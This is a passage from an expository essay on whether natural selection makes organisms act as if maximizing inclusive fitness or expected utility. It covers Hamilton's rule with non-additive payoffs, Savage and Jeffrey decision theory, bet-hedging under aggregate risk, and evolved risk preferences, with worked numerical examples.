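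When p = 0.6, four in five helpers have partners who help, so helpers average 0.8 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.58. Three in ten non-helpers have partners who help, so non-helpers average 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, and helping becomes rarer. In general, the helpers' average minus the non-helpers' average is −0.2 + 0.3p, so helping spreads only if more than two thirds of the population already helps.

Suppose an animal maximizes its own payoff plus half its partner's, and expects its partner to help with probability p. If the partner helps, helping lowers the animal's own payoff by 0.9 and raises the partner's by 2.6, for a net gain of 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. If the partner doesn't help, helping lowers the animal's own payoff by 1.5 and raises the partner's by 2, for a net loss of 0.5. The expected net gain from helping is therefore 0.9p − 0.5, so the animal helps when p is above about 0.556. When p is between 0.556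 and 0.667, the animal would help even though selection is eliminating helpers, so the inclusive-fitness model predicts the wrong direction of selection.

The two calculations differ only in how they treat the bonus for mutual help. Without it, both value helping at rb − c = −0.5, whatever p is. The selection calculation adds the helper's own bonus of 0.6, multiplied by the chance that a helper's partner also helps, which makes 0.3 + 0.3p. The maximizing animal counts its own bonus and half its partner's, 0.9 in total, but multiplies this by p, the smaller chance that a random member of the population helps, which makes 0.9p. These amounts are equal only at p = 0.5.

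### Looking for a different maximand

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, analyse this game for any cost c, benefit b, bonus d and relatedness r. Selection favours helping when

rb − c + d[r + p(1 − r)] > 0

whereas an animal that maximizes its own payoff plus r times its partner's helps when

rb − c + d(1 + r)p > 0

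They compare the outcomes of selection with the Nash equilibria of a game between maximizers. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The equilibria match the outcomes of selection when d is zero, but can differ from them when it isn't.

In the game above, the mismatch is fairly mild. Both calculations imply that a population made up entirely of helpers, or entirely of non-helpers, stays as it is. They differ on which of these a population with 60% helpers will approach. But if the cost rises to 1.7, universal helping is still an equilibrium for the maximizers, while selection opposes helping at every frequency.

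Okasha and Martens find that the match is restored by another quantity, which Grafen suggested in 1979, long before his formal Darwinism project. An animal maximizing it reasons as if its partner will copy its choice with probability r and otherwise act independently. In our game, helping is then worth 1.1 if an independent partner would help and 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.2 if it would not. Not helping is worth 1 and 0 in the same two cases. The average advantage of helping is therefore 0.1p − 0.2(1 − p) = −0.2 + 0.3p, the same as its advantage under selection.

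So organisms can still act as if maximizing something when payoffs are non-additive, though the quantity they maximize may differ. Okasha and Martens do not know whether their positive result extends to animals with several partners, populations divided into classes, or species with two copies of each gene. They also assume that relatedness stays constant as helping spreads. If relatedness changed, so would any utility function that includes it, and they regard a goal that shifts with gene frequencies as trivial. This resembles the earlier objection to explaining every new choice by a change in utilities.

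Levin and Grafen reply that critics of this sort did not use Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness. Okasha and Martens acknowledge that they add r times the partner's entire payoff, whereas Hamilton removed the help an animal receives and added only the effects it causes. This difference does not affect the animal's choice when payoffs are additive, but Okasha and Martens argue that when payoffs are non-additive, there is no clear way to decide how much of each payoff a particular animal caused.

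The game supports them. On one natural reading of "caused", the animal causes whatever difference its act makes, given what its partner does. This again gives gains of 0.4 and −0.5, and the same wrong threshold. If we instead credit the animal with only half of each bonus that arises from mutual help, the gain from helping is (−1.5 + 0.3) + 0.5 × (2 + 0.3) = −0.05 with a helpful partner and −0.5 with an unhelpful one, so the animal should never help. Hamilton's definition therefore doesn't settle the matter unless we specify how to divide the bonus.

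### Relatives who act alike

When payoffs are additive, selection can also favour a different action from the one a deliberating animal would choose, if the animal cares only about its own offspring. In the game above, not helping is better for the animal whatever its partner does, since 2 exceeds 1.1 and 0 exceeds −1.5. A rational animal with this aim would therefore never help, but selection sometimes favours helping. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Elliott Sober both raised this problem in the 1990s. Sober used the name "heuristic of personification" for the assumption that selection favours a trait exactly when a rational individual trying to maximize its fitness would choose it. The heuristic fails when relatives act alike, because helpers then receive more help than non-helpers.

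Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, traces the failure to the choice of decision theory. In Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, an agent weights outcomes by the probabilities of states of the world, and those probabilities are the same for every act. This suits animals that meet at random. Richard Jeffrey's version, from his book *The Logic of Decision*, uses the probability of each state conditional on the act. If a helper's partner is more likely to help than a non-helper's partner, Jeffrey's formula uses the higher probability when evaluating helping.

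Jeffrey's theory is controversial as advice to people because someone deciding whether to help an identical twin might count her own decision to help as good news about what the twin will do, even though it has no influence on the twin. The objection has less force in evolutionary biology, where nobody is deliberating and the carriers of a gene do meet one another more often than chance would predict.

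We can combine either kind of probability with either kind of payoff in our game:

| What the animal maximizes | Probability that the partner helps | When the animal helps |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Same for both acts (Savage) | Never |
| Own payoff | Conditional on the act (Jeffrey) | p above 0.667 |
| Own payoff plus half the partner's | Same for both acts (Savage) | p above 0.556 |
| Own payoff plus half the partner's | Conditional on the act (Jeffrey) | Always |

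Only Jeffrey's calculation with the animal's own payoffs matches selection. Adding the partner's payoffs to a calculation that already uses conditional probabilities counts relatedness twice, so the animal helps even when nobody else does.

Skyrms gives an example in which adding the partner's payoff to a player's own gives a badly wrong answer. Two defectors get 2 each, and two cooperators get 3 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. If the players are clones, each always meets its own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation must win. But clones have a relatedness of 1, so the partner's payoff is added in full. Each player's total is then 4 if both defect, 6 if both cooperate, and 8 if one defects and the other cooperates. A player with these payoffs should do the opposite of what most others do, which suggests a stable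 mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Hamilton described this procedure in 1971, and it works for his example, where the payoffs are additive. Skyrms thinks Hamilton's 1964 definition was sound. He takes the correct adjustment for relatedness to be the difference between Jeffrey's expectation and Savage's. At p = 0.6 in our game, this adjustment adds 0.52 to the value of helping and subtracts 0.60 from the value of not helping. No single weight on the partner's payoff produces those two numbers at every frequency. If payoffs are additive, however, Skyrms can derive Hamilton's rule from Jeffrey's theory, with relatedness equal to a cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator minus a defector's chance of meeting one.

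The philosopher Johannes Martens defends Savage's model for inclusive-fitness payoffs, provided that the payoffs are additive and no animal can manipulate or coerce another. The second condition makes sense because Savage's probabilities do not vary with the act, but if an animal can force its partner to help, the partner's behaviour depends partly on what the animal does. If the payoffs are not additive, the model again gives the wrong threshold of 0.556.

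The defence is attractive partly because it ties the animal's choice to what the animal can bring about. In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens compares inclusive fitness to causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects and ignores what they merely indicate. He argues that neighbour-modulated fitness, though mathematically equivalent, leaves the causes ambiguous. Jeffrey's version predicts selection in more games, but partly by crediting a helper with help that its own act did not cause. However, Martens's *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility* (2022) questions whether the utility in the maximizing-agent analogy can be understood as inclusive fitness at all.

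### Populations that no mutant can invade

In the games so far, each animal either always helps or never helps. The case for inclusive fitness as what animals act as if maximizing is stronger if they can also help some of the time. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, give the conditions under which an individual can be said to maximize its inclusive fitness. In their fairly general model, animals live in groups, some disperse, and classes such as queens and workers may have different traits.

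Their results concern uninvadable populations, in which every feasible mutant that behaves differently from the rest dies out. Maximization has to mean best response, where an animal does as well as it can given what the others are doing. Selection also has to be weak for each individual to have its own inclusive fitness. In general, the quantity that uninvadable populations maximize is a property of all the carriers of a gene in a given class. It depends on how those carriers are distributed among groups, which depends on events in earlier generations that no individual controls. Under weak selection, those events can be neglected to a first approximation, and each individual appears to maximize its own inclusive fitness.

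Whether the inclusive-fitness model fits can depend on which mutants are feasible. Suppose helping costs 0.6 and still gives the partner 2, but mutual help takes a further 0.6 from each animal, as with the second sentry. If animals can only help always or never, the population settles with one third of them helping. An animal maximizing its own payoff plus half its partner's would be indifferent only if four ninths of the population helped, so the model looks wrong. But suppose a mutant appears that helps on four ninths of occasions. It averages about 0.41 offspring above the baseline, compared with 0.33 for the others, and spreads. Once all the animals do this, any mutant that helps more often or less often does worse, and helping four ninths of the time is a best response by the inclusive-fitness calculation.

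The one-third population had therefore stopped changing only because better mutants had not arisen. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that may make several temporary stops, depending on genetic details, before its final one.

The game where helping reduces the helper's offspring by 1.7 and mutual help adds 0.6 shows why weak selection is needed. The inclusive-fitness calculation favours universal helping there. In a population where everyone always helps, a mutant that helps less often fails if it still helps on more than a third of occasions, as one that helps nine times out of ten does. But a mutant that never helps invades, because it averages 1 offspring above the baseline while the helpers average 0.9. The calculation correctly predicts the fate of mutants that differ slightly from the rest of the population, but it can be wrong about mutants that differ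 a lot.

Even when a maximand exists, it may not be a recognizable goal. Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, consider animals that sacrifice themselves with probability z. An animal's expected number of offspring is proportional to (1 − z) times (1 + az′), where z′ is its neighbour's probability of self-sacrifice and a measures the benefit. Evolution by small steps leads the population to

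z = (aR − 1) / [a(1 + R)]

where R is relatedness. With a = 4 and R = 0.5, each animal has a one in six chance of sacrificing itself. The population evolves as if its members were maximizing log(1 − z) + R log(1 + az). (The paper prints a minus sign before log(1 − z), but its solution requires a plus.) As Lehmann and Rousset point out, neither logarithm corresponds to anything clear about the survival or reproduction of the animals involved. The analogy with a maximizing agent is still correct, but a field biologist gains little from it, because she could hardly have guessed the goal before working out the evolution.

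### Doubts about maximization in general

Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013) that the case for inclusive-fitness maximization always depends on additive payoffs, and that evolution does not in general maximize anything else either. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, also thinks it implausible that frequency-dependent selection maximizes any quantity closely related to fitness. Okasha and Martens agree about inclusive fitness, but their own maximand is a counterexample to the claim that evolution never maximizes anything, at least for simple games and if best responses count as maximization. Counting them makes the result much weaker, because animals that all make best responses can still have a low mean fitness.

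The objections in Birch, *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, would hold even if every payoff were additive. Grafen's results describe a population with no scope for selection (no individual is fitter than any other) and no potential for selection (no available phenotype would do better). Birch shows that such a population need not be stable. Suppose animals with two different versions of a gene have the best phenotype, and the whole population consists of them. After one round of random mating, half the offspring have two copies of the same version and an inferior phenotype. Conversely, the population in the sickle-cell case is stable even though scope and potential for selection remain.

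Birch also points out that Grafen's results don't imply that a population will get closer to the best phenotype over time. In some species, three strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each spreads at the expense of the last, and the population cycles without improving. Grafen's theorems hold at every step of the cycle, but they don't show how often such cycles occur in nature. Grafen himself has said that predicting optimal behaviour would require further assumptions about how populations change.

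### A rule that can't be wrong

Defenders of inclusive fitness often reply that Hamilton's rule holds whether or not payoffs are additive, which is true of one version of the rule. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha 2015) distinguishes a general version that is always true from an approximate one for weak selection and a special one that needs further restrictive assumptions. In the general version, biologists calculate the cost and benefit by linear regression, fitting the straight-line relationship that best predicts how many offspring an animal has from its own behaviour and its partner's.

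In the game we began with, the regression gives a cost of 1.18 and a benefit of 2.32 when 60% of the population helps. Half the benefit is 1.16, which is less than the cost, so the rule correctly implies that helping declines. At 70%, the cost is 1.16 and half the benefit of 2.34 is 1.17, so the rule correctly implies that helping spreads. But the "cost of helping" differs between the two cases even though the game is the same. Okasha and Martens conclude that such figures can't serve as an animal's utilities, and that no principle about individual maximization follows from the general rule.

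van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, goes further. He shows that the regression version is one of a whole family of rules, which differ in the statistical model used to describe how fitness depends on behaviour. Every member of the family is correct for any population whatever, so being always true can't be a reason for preferring the familiar one. In one demonstration he simulated a population in which the number of offspring rose with the square of a genetic score. The linear version still gave the change between generations exactly, but its slope was nowhere near the true linear effect, which was zero. The remedy is to choose the rule whose statistical model fits the case. If that has been done properly, the quantities that the rule treats as constants don't vary with the composition of the population.

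Our game needs one extra term:

rb − c + d × (chance that a helper's partner helps) > 0

The cost, benefit and bonus now stay at 1.5, 2 and 0.6 regardless of what share of the population helps, and only the last factor varies. David Queller proposed rules with additional terms in 1985 and introduced the regression version in 1992.

The referees' published reports on van Veelen's paper suggest that the debate is still open, although the University of Amsterdam's press release, *The science of sacrifice* (2025), quotes him as saying that the result closes it. One referee welcomed the paper as a possible step towards reconciliation but doubted that field biologists could estimate so many parameters. Another rejected its premise, arguing that most specialists already consider the existing rule exact and fully general, and that an exact rule needs no corrections to improve its fit. van Veelen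 agrees that the existing rule applies everywhere, but he objects that its costs and benefits can be meaningless, and the referee's argument about exactness doesn't answer that objection.

Many users of the regression version say that they are only describing a given population, not inferring how it works. A third referee accepted this, but noted that they then speak of "costs" and "benefits", or of what the rule "predicts", which requires the inference they say they aren't making. Similarly, one can summarize a gambler's past bets with a utility function without knowing why he made them.

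No observation can conflict with Hamilton's rule if its costs and benefits come from regression. Van Veelen therefore considers all twelve studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests misconceived. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018), van Veelen had shown that violations are possible if biologists instead calculate costs and benefits from what would have happened if the actor had behaved differently.

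But van Veelen's new rules don't turn Hamilton's into a forecasting tool. The mathematician Benjamin Allen observes in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that his method, like the older regression, starts from a population change that the investigator already knows. Its advantage is that its parameters can describe what the animals do to one another. To predict the next generation, a biologist still needs reason to think those parameters will stay the same.

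### Knowing where the model fails

A biologist who finds that animals do not maximize inclusive fitness can test possible causes by measuring whether help is worth more to an animal that is also helping, whether relatedness changes as helping spreads, and whether intermediate behaviour is feasible. She can then calculate how each answer changes the prediction. In the game we began with, if she knows the bonus for mutual help, she can predict that the usual model will fail when between 56% and 67% of the population helps, and by how much, without waiting for a surprising observation and then adjusting the animal's utilities to fit it.

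Birch suggests that when a trait comes close to maximizing fitness, biologists should treat this as evidence that the special conditions for maximization held during its evolution, and then look for independent signs of those conditions. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte 2020) compares global approaches to maximization with local ones such as Okasha and Martens's. Even a global principle would have to be derived from how genes spread, and the derivation would show which populations it covered.

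## Whether natural selection favours expected utility in choices between gambles

The representation theorem for inclusive fitness doesn't distinguish a sure gain from a gamble with the same average. Selection may favour one over the other, depending on whether the animals that gamble win and lose together.

Consider two inherited types of animal that live for one generation, reproduce asexually and don't affect each other. A safe animal always leaves 2 offspring. A risky animal leaves either 1 or an average of 3.5, with equal odds.

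Suppose first that the risk is idiosyncratic, meaning that outcomes are independent across individuals. Each risky animal might run its own chance of meeting a predator. In a large population, about half of the risky animals do well in every generation, so their number multiplies by almost exactly 2.25. After ten generations, 1,000 risky animals have become about 3.3 million and 1,000 safe animals about 1.0 million.

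Suppose instead that the risk is aggregate, meaning that everyone shares the outcome, as in a drought. The whole risky type multiplies by 3.5 in a good generation and by 1 in a bad one. After five good and five bad generations, 1,000 animals become only about 525,000. The type's growth factor per generation is the geometric mean, √(1 × 3.5) ≈ 1.87, and it loses to the safe type. The betting program also used the geometric mean, but here it matters because populations grow by multiplication.

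Sharing the risk doesn't lower the *expected* size of the risky population, which is still about 3.3 million after ten generations. But rare runs of luck account for much of that average. Ten good generations in a row, which have a probability of about one in a thousand, produce 276 million animals. The chance that the risky type outnumbers the safe one is 38% after ten generations, 14% after a hundred and less than 0.1% after a thousand.

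### Robson's theorem

The economist Arthur Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, used a model of this kind to find the fittest attitude to risk. In a fixed environment, where all risk is idiosyncratic, selection favours the type with the most expected offspring. Expected utility over goods follows from this. If x units of food give an animal f(x) expected offspring, selection ranks gambles over food by

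Σ p(x) · f(x)

so f does the work of a utility function. Suppose f is the square root, and an animal can have either 5 units of food for certain or an equal chance of 9 or 1. The certain meal is worth √5 ≈ 2.24 offspring and the gamble is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the animal should avoid the gamble although both options average 5 units. A biologist could discover f by giving animals different amounts of food and counting their young, without ever watching them choose.

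In a varying environment, let p(s) be the probability of state s, such as a wet or a dry year, and let r(s) be the average number of offspring that a type leaves in that state. The type with the highest value of

Σ p(s) · log r(s)

takes over in the long run. Individual luck enters this formula before the logarithm, as part of the average r(s), while environmental luck enters after it. The logarithm penalizes variation, so the favoured type is less averse to idiosyncratic risk than to aggregate risk.

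Expected utility still works if all the risk is aggregate. Okasha (2011) points out in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* that an animal whose utility is the logarithm of its number of offspring will then choose as selection requires. A problem arises when animals face both kinds of risk. An even chance of 1 or 3.5 offspring is worth 2.25 if the risk is idiosyncratic and 1.87 if it is aggregate, but a single animal faces the same lottery in both cases, and no utility function defined on its own offspring can give that lottery two values.

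Selection can even favour a gamble that looks worse. Suppose one type takes the aggregate gamble above, while another takes an idiosyncratic gamble that yields 3.5 offspring with probability 0.48 and otherwise 1. The second type grows by a factor of 0.48 × 3.5 + 0.52 × 1 = 2.2 per generation, compared with 1.87 for the first. Yet the two gambles have the same possible outcomes, and the second gives each individual a smaller chance of the better one. Economists call such a gamble stochastically dominated, and nobody who maximizes expected utility and prefers more offspring to fewer would choose it over the other. The second type would grow faster with any probability of 3.5 offspring above about 35%.

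### When the best strategy is to randomize

So far, each animal has always made the same choice. Suppose instead that animals can inherit a tendency to take the aggregate gamble some of the time, each deciding independently. If they take it a third of the time, the population multiplies by 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 1.67 in a bad generation and by 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 3.5 = 2.5 in a good one. The geometric mean is about 2.04, which is higher than for any other frequency of gambling, including never and always.

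This is another departure from expected utility, because the expected utility of randomizing between two options is an average of their expected utilities and so can't exceed both. Biologists call such randomizing bet-hedging.

Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, use a more drastic example. In 60% of generations, action a yields 3 offspring and action b yields none, and in the other 40% the outcomes are reversed. A type that always chooses a dies out in the first generation that favours b. The fastest-growing type chooses a 60% of the time and b 40%, and multiplies by about 1.53 per generation. If each individual faced its own independent draw, always choosing a would multiply a type by 1.8 per generation, and the 60:40 mixture by only 1.56. Brennan and Lo suggest that this explains probability matching, in which people guessing the tosses of a biased coin say "heads" about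 as often as heads comes up, although they would be right more often if they always guessed the more likely side.

### Offspring relative to everyone else's

Philip Curry, drawing on work by Grafen and the biologist John McNamara, argued in 2001 that expected utility can survive if we change what the utilities attach to. Selection depends on how a type does compared with its rivals. Let r̄(s) be the average number of offspring in the whole population in state s. If an animal's utility is its own number of offspring divided by that average, its expected utility is

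Σ p(s) · r(s) / r̄(s)

In the population that gambles one third of the time, the average number of offspring is 1.67 in a bad generation and 2.5 in a good one. An animal that plays safe gets 2/1.67 = 1.2 times the average in a bad generation and 2/2.5 = 0.8 times the average in a good one, so its expected ratio is 1. An animal that gambles gets 0.6 times the average in a bad generation and 1.4 times in a good one, so its expected ratio is also 1. Neither choice is better, so the mixture is consistent with every animal maximizing its expected relative offspring.

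However, the formula identifies the best strategy only if r̄(s) comes from a population that already uses that strategy and if the available strategies include mixtures. In a population where everyone else plays safe, gambling has a higher expected ratio than playing safe (2.25/2 = 1.125), even though a line of animals that always gambled would multiply by 1.87 while the rest multiplied by 2.

Curry's redescription resembles the earlier splitting of "tea" into two outcomes. As Okasha notes, a richer description of the options can often remove apparent irrationality. In the biological case, though, there is a reason for the new description that is independent of the animal's choices, because a gene's frequency depends on its carriers' relative success.

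Real animals may not have such utilities. Okasha thinks selection could fairly easily make animals care about their kin, but that most animals probably can't keep track of their offspring relative to the population average. If selection can only make them care about their own offspring, or about food and sex, we should expect them to violate expected utility.

*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino 2025) describes an experiment in which Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino looked for a related effect in people. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. The subject earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average, whereas someone indifferent to risk would have stacked 25. They stacked fewer when the same laser also determined the earnings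 of 30 other people. This happened both when they chose the stack height for everybody and when they chose only for themselves, so reluctance to take risks with other people's money cannot fully explain it. The effect disappeared when their own stack hung from the ceiling, so that they tended to win when the others lost.

Standard expected utility over one's own money predicts no difference between these conditions. The result fits the evolutionary prediction, but the effect was small, roughly the size of the usual difference in risk aversion between men and women. The experiment also doesn't show where the preference came from, because people who had learned from their culture to value being richer than others might choose in the same way.

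### Allais's two reasons for avoiding a gamble

Okasha argues that evolution fits better with non-expected-utility theories, which relax the independence axiom. The economist Maurice Allais, an early critic of that axiom, distinguished two reasons for preferring $5 to an even chance of $10 or nothing. A person might value the second $5 less than the first, or she might dislike risk itself. Expected utility theory represents both with a utility function that flattens as wealth increases.

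Okasha retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson that illustrates the difference. A professional gambler prefers one copy of a book to a fair coin toss for three copies or none. A utility theorist concludes that he is risk-averse. The gambler protests that he takes risks for a living and merely has no use for a second copy.

Orthodox theorists reject the distinction because they hold the behaviouristic interpretation of utility. They think numbers for how much more a person values one sure thing than another get their meaning only from her choices among lotteries. Allais held the mentalistic interpretation, and thought a reasonable person could consider how widely her utilities varied across a gamble's outcomes as well as their average.

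The biological version of his distinction doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because we can count offspring whether or not an animal ever gambles. In the earlier choice between 5 units of food and an even chance of 9 or 1, with offspring equal to the square root of food, the certain meal yields 2.24 offspring. The gamble yields an average of 2, which is 0.24 lower because of diminishing returns from food. If the risk is aggregate, so that all the animals win or lose together, the gamble's growth rate falls by another 0.27, to √(3 × 1) ≈ 1.73. A biologist could measure the two reductions separately, the first by feeding animals and counting their offspring, and the second by finding out how closely their fortunes are correlated.

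The biologist John Gillespie expressed the second cost as a penalty for variance. For a type's fitness he gave the approximate formulas

- idiosyncratic risk: mean − variance/N
- aggregate risk: mean − variance/2

where N is the population size. The second works best when average numbers of offspring are close to 1, so we can measure our original gamble in multiples of the safe type's 2. Its outcomes are then 0.5 and 1.75, with a mean of 1.125 and a variance of 0.39. Under aggregate risk its fitness is about 1.125 − 0.195 = 0.93, less than the safe type's 1. In a population of 1,000, the penalty for idiosyncratic risk is only 0.0004. Okasha notes that if we replace offspring with utility, Gillespie's formula expresses what Allais meant by a real aversion to risk.

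Okasha finds a further parallel between McNamara's work and non-expected-utility theories, many of which average utilities with decision weights that differ from the probabilities. McNamara showed that selection maximizes a weighted average of offspring, in which each state's weight is proportional to p(s)/r̄(s). In the population that gambles one third of the time, the bad state gets a weight of 0.6 and the good state 0.4, although each has a probability of one half. With those weights, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2, the same as playing safe.

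This parallel is weaker than it looks, because rearranging McNamara's formula gives Curry's, an ordinary expected utility with a different quantity as the utility. McNamara's weights also come from the condition of the population in each state, whereas the weights in the economists' theories usually depend on an outcome's rank within the gamble. The parallel with Allais's distinction is more convincing because it concerns causes. Even if one logarithmic utility function can represent an animal's choices under aggregate risk, diminishing returns and shared risk are still separate reasons why selection produced those choices.

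As further evidence, Okasha mentions experiments in which rats violated independence in roughly the way people do. A common evolutionary origin could explain this, but he grants that nobody has shown selection would produce those particular violations.

### Deriving expected utility from selection

Other theorists have derived expected utility from evolution. In 1986 Edi Karni and David Schmeidler based it on self-preservation. To see why this might work, suppose a gamble gives each outcome x with probability p(x), and an animal survives that outcome with probability s(x). Its chance of surviving the gamble is then Σ p(x) · s(x), so an animal that maximizes its chance of survival also maximizes expected utility, with s as its utility function. Independence follows too, because mixing two gambles with the same third option can't reverse which one offers the better chance of survival.

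However, an individual's chance of survival differs from its lineage's. Okasha compares a 5% yearly risk of being eaten by a predator with a 5% yearly risk of a winter that kills every member of the population. Someone who cares only about her own survival this year should regard the two risks as equal. But a large population can replace the animals lost to predators, whereas it has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding a fatal winter for a hundred years.

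William Cooper went further in 1987 and offered a biological derivation of Savage's axioms for expected utility. Savage's theory derives both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from her preferences, so Cooper's project covers beliefs too. Cooper (2009), in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, presents a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies conform to Savage's postulates.

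The proof assumes a particular model of the population, which Cooper calls Model 1. Such assumptions matter because, as Robson's dominated gamble shows, a derivation whose outcomes are simply an animal's own offspring can't cover populations that face both kinds of risk. In *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice*, Cooper also calls for evolutionary theory to supply a more general theory of rationality than the classical one.

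Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population with any preference other than expected logarithmic utility will almost certainly become negligible in size relative to a population that has it. Okasha objects that this holds only when all the risk is aggregate. Our example supports his objection. A logarithmic maximizer would refuse the gamble between 1 and 3.5 offspring even when the risk was idiosyncratic, because half the logarithm of 3.5 is less than the logarithm of 2. Its type would double each generation and be outgrown by the gamblers, who multiply by 2.25.

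### Timing and repeated gambles

In Robson's model, animals reproduce once, all at the same time. Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, consider populations that grow continuously. They distinguish two types of aggregate risk. Environmental variations change birth and death rates, while natural disasters kill part of the population at once.

With environmental variations, selection favours the same attitude to aggregate and idiosyncratic risk. Suppose a population's growth rate is 10% a year half the time and 50% a year the other half, compounded continuously. In the long run it grows as fast as a population with a steady rate of 30%, because successive growth rates add up in the exponent. Expected utility therefore applies even when the whole population shares the risk.

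Disasters reduce a population's long-run growth rate more than the same average number of independent deaths would. For example, a drought that kills 90% of a population once every 20 years on average reduces the growth rate by (log 10)/20, or about 11.5 percentage points a year. If the same average number of deaths occurred independently and at a steady rate, the reduction would be only 0.9/20, or 4.5 points.

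The result for environmental variations depends on birth and death rates being the same at every age, which means that newborn animals can reproduce immediately. Robson and Robalino report that Robson and Larry Samuelson restored the difference between the two kinds of risk by letting those rates vary with age. In their model, idiosyncratic risk usually, but not always, has the advantage. If all reproduction happens at one age, the results are essentially the same as in Robson's original model.

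The number of gambles in a lifetime can also affect which strategy wins. Kolodny and Stern (2017), in *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics, life history*, simulated competition between strategies and found that this number, population size and how the population reproduces can all have large and unexpected effects. Suppose each generation in our example has two seasons, each with its own shared draw that determines half of an animal's offspring. A risky animal now leaves 1, 2.25 or 3.5 offspring, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The geometric mean rises from 1.87 to about 2.05, so the risky type beats the safe one even though all the risk is still aggregate.

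### Populations with varied attitudes to risk

A population can also hedge if its members differ. *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2021) describes animals that choose between one offspring for certain and a gamble that yields 4 or 0.25 with equal odds, with the same result for all who take it. If all of them play safe or all gamble, the population doesn't grow in the long run. If half gamble, it grows in the long run by a factor of √(2.5 × 0.625) = 1.25 per generation. Inherited differences in risk aversion can produce such a split even if no individual randomizes or knows what the others are doing.

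Heller and Nehama work out the best distribution of attitudes to risk in a population. The least risk-averse member values a gamble at its ordinary average, and the most risk-averse at its harmonic mean. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the average of 1/x, where x is the outcome, and it gives bad outcomes more influence than the geometric mean does. For our gamble between 1 and 3.5, these values are 2.25 and 1.56. Under this distribution, one third of the population values the gamble at more than 2, so the same share gambles as under the best randomizing strategy.

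Many individuals in this best population don't maximize expected utility. The median member prefers a sure 3 offspring to a gamble that yields 20 with probability 1/4 and 1.5 otherwise. But if we mix each option half and half with an even chance of 10 or 15, her preference reverses, which violates the independence axiom.

Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices to measure how much growth a population would lose if all its members maximized expected utility. When everyone had logarithmic utility, growth was 2.1% below the optimum. The loss was about 0.15% when people had different utility functions, with a standard measure of risk aversion spread evenly from indifference to risk up to the level at which a person values a gamble at the harmonic mean of its payoffs. In this model, selection favours violations of expected utility, but a varied population of expected-utility maximizers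 does almost as well. The advantage of the exact optimum might be too small to matter in a real population, especially if the more complicated preferences had other disadvantages.

### Pessimism about probabilities

Price and Jones (2020), in *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk*, begin with herders in northern Kenya. Goat herds grow about three times as fast as camel herds, yet herders with enough goats trade some of them for camels. Good years can't make up for a year in which the household fails. A household that keeps a mixed herd, mostly camels, has a nearly 70% chance of surviving long term, compared with 0.4% for one that keeps only goats.

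In Price and Jones's model, an animal judges its options by average fertility or survival, since it can't observe long-run fitness. These averages overstate how fast a lineage grows in a variable environment. Price and Jones argue that selection could correct this by making animals underweight the chances of good outcomes. They use rank-dependent utility, a non-expected-utility theory that orders outcomes from best to worst and weights each according to its probability and its place in the order. Because the weights depend on rank, an animal that follows this theory avoids stochastically dominated gambles.

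An animal that counted offspring at face value would reach the correct figure of 1.87 for our aggregate gamble if it treated the 50% chance of 3.5 offspring as a chance of about 35%. This is the same chance of success at which, earlier, the idiosyncratic gamble gave the same growth rate as the aggregate one.

But the right amount of pessimism varies from gamble to gamble. For an even chance of 1 or 1.5 offspring, the geometric mean is about 1.22, so the animal would have to treat its 50% chance of 1.5 as about 45%. For an idiosyncratic gamble in a large population, it should not adjust the probability. Price and Jones show that the correction must be pessimistic, but not that one fixed weighting function would suit every gamble an animal meets. They recognize that the best weighting depends on which gambles an organism faces and how those vary over time. Experiments usually find that people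 *over*weight small chances of good outcomes, which seems to conflict with this pessimism. Price and Jones reply that such experiments have trouble separating distorted probabilities from the shape of the utility function.

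## How selection for fitness shapes an organism's own preferences

We can't infer what an animal wants from a proof that it acts as if maximizing its fitness. Two squirrels might live in a wood where burying nuts is the best way to survive the winter and raise young. One simply likes burying nuts, while the other wants descendants and has worked out that buried nuts will help. They behave identically, so selection can't favour either. But if a householder starts putting out food every day, the second squirrel may stop burying nuts, while the first will carry on.

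Grafen's theorems apply equally to behaviour that comes from a reflex, a craving or a calculation. To predict what each squirrel will do in the garden, we need to know its proximate mechanism, which is the process inside the animal, such as hunger, that directly produces its behaviour.

### Why an animal might want food as well as offspring

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why evolution didn't give us a utility function that contains only offspring. A rational creature with that utility function would still eat, but only as a means to an end, whereas people enjoy food for its own sake. Rayo and Robson's explanation is that selection and individual choice reflect different information. Selection could shape preferences around the fact that fatty food reliably helped our ancestors survive over many generations, which no individual could easily discover,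 but only the individual can see where the food is today.

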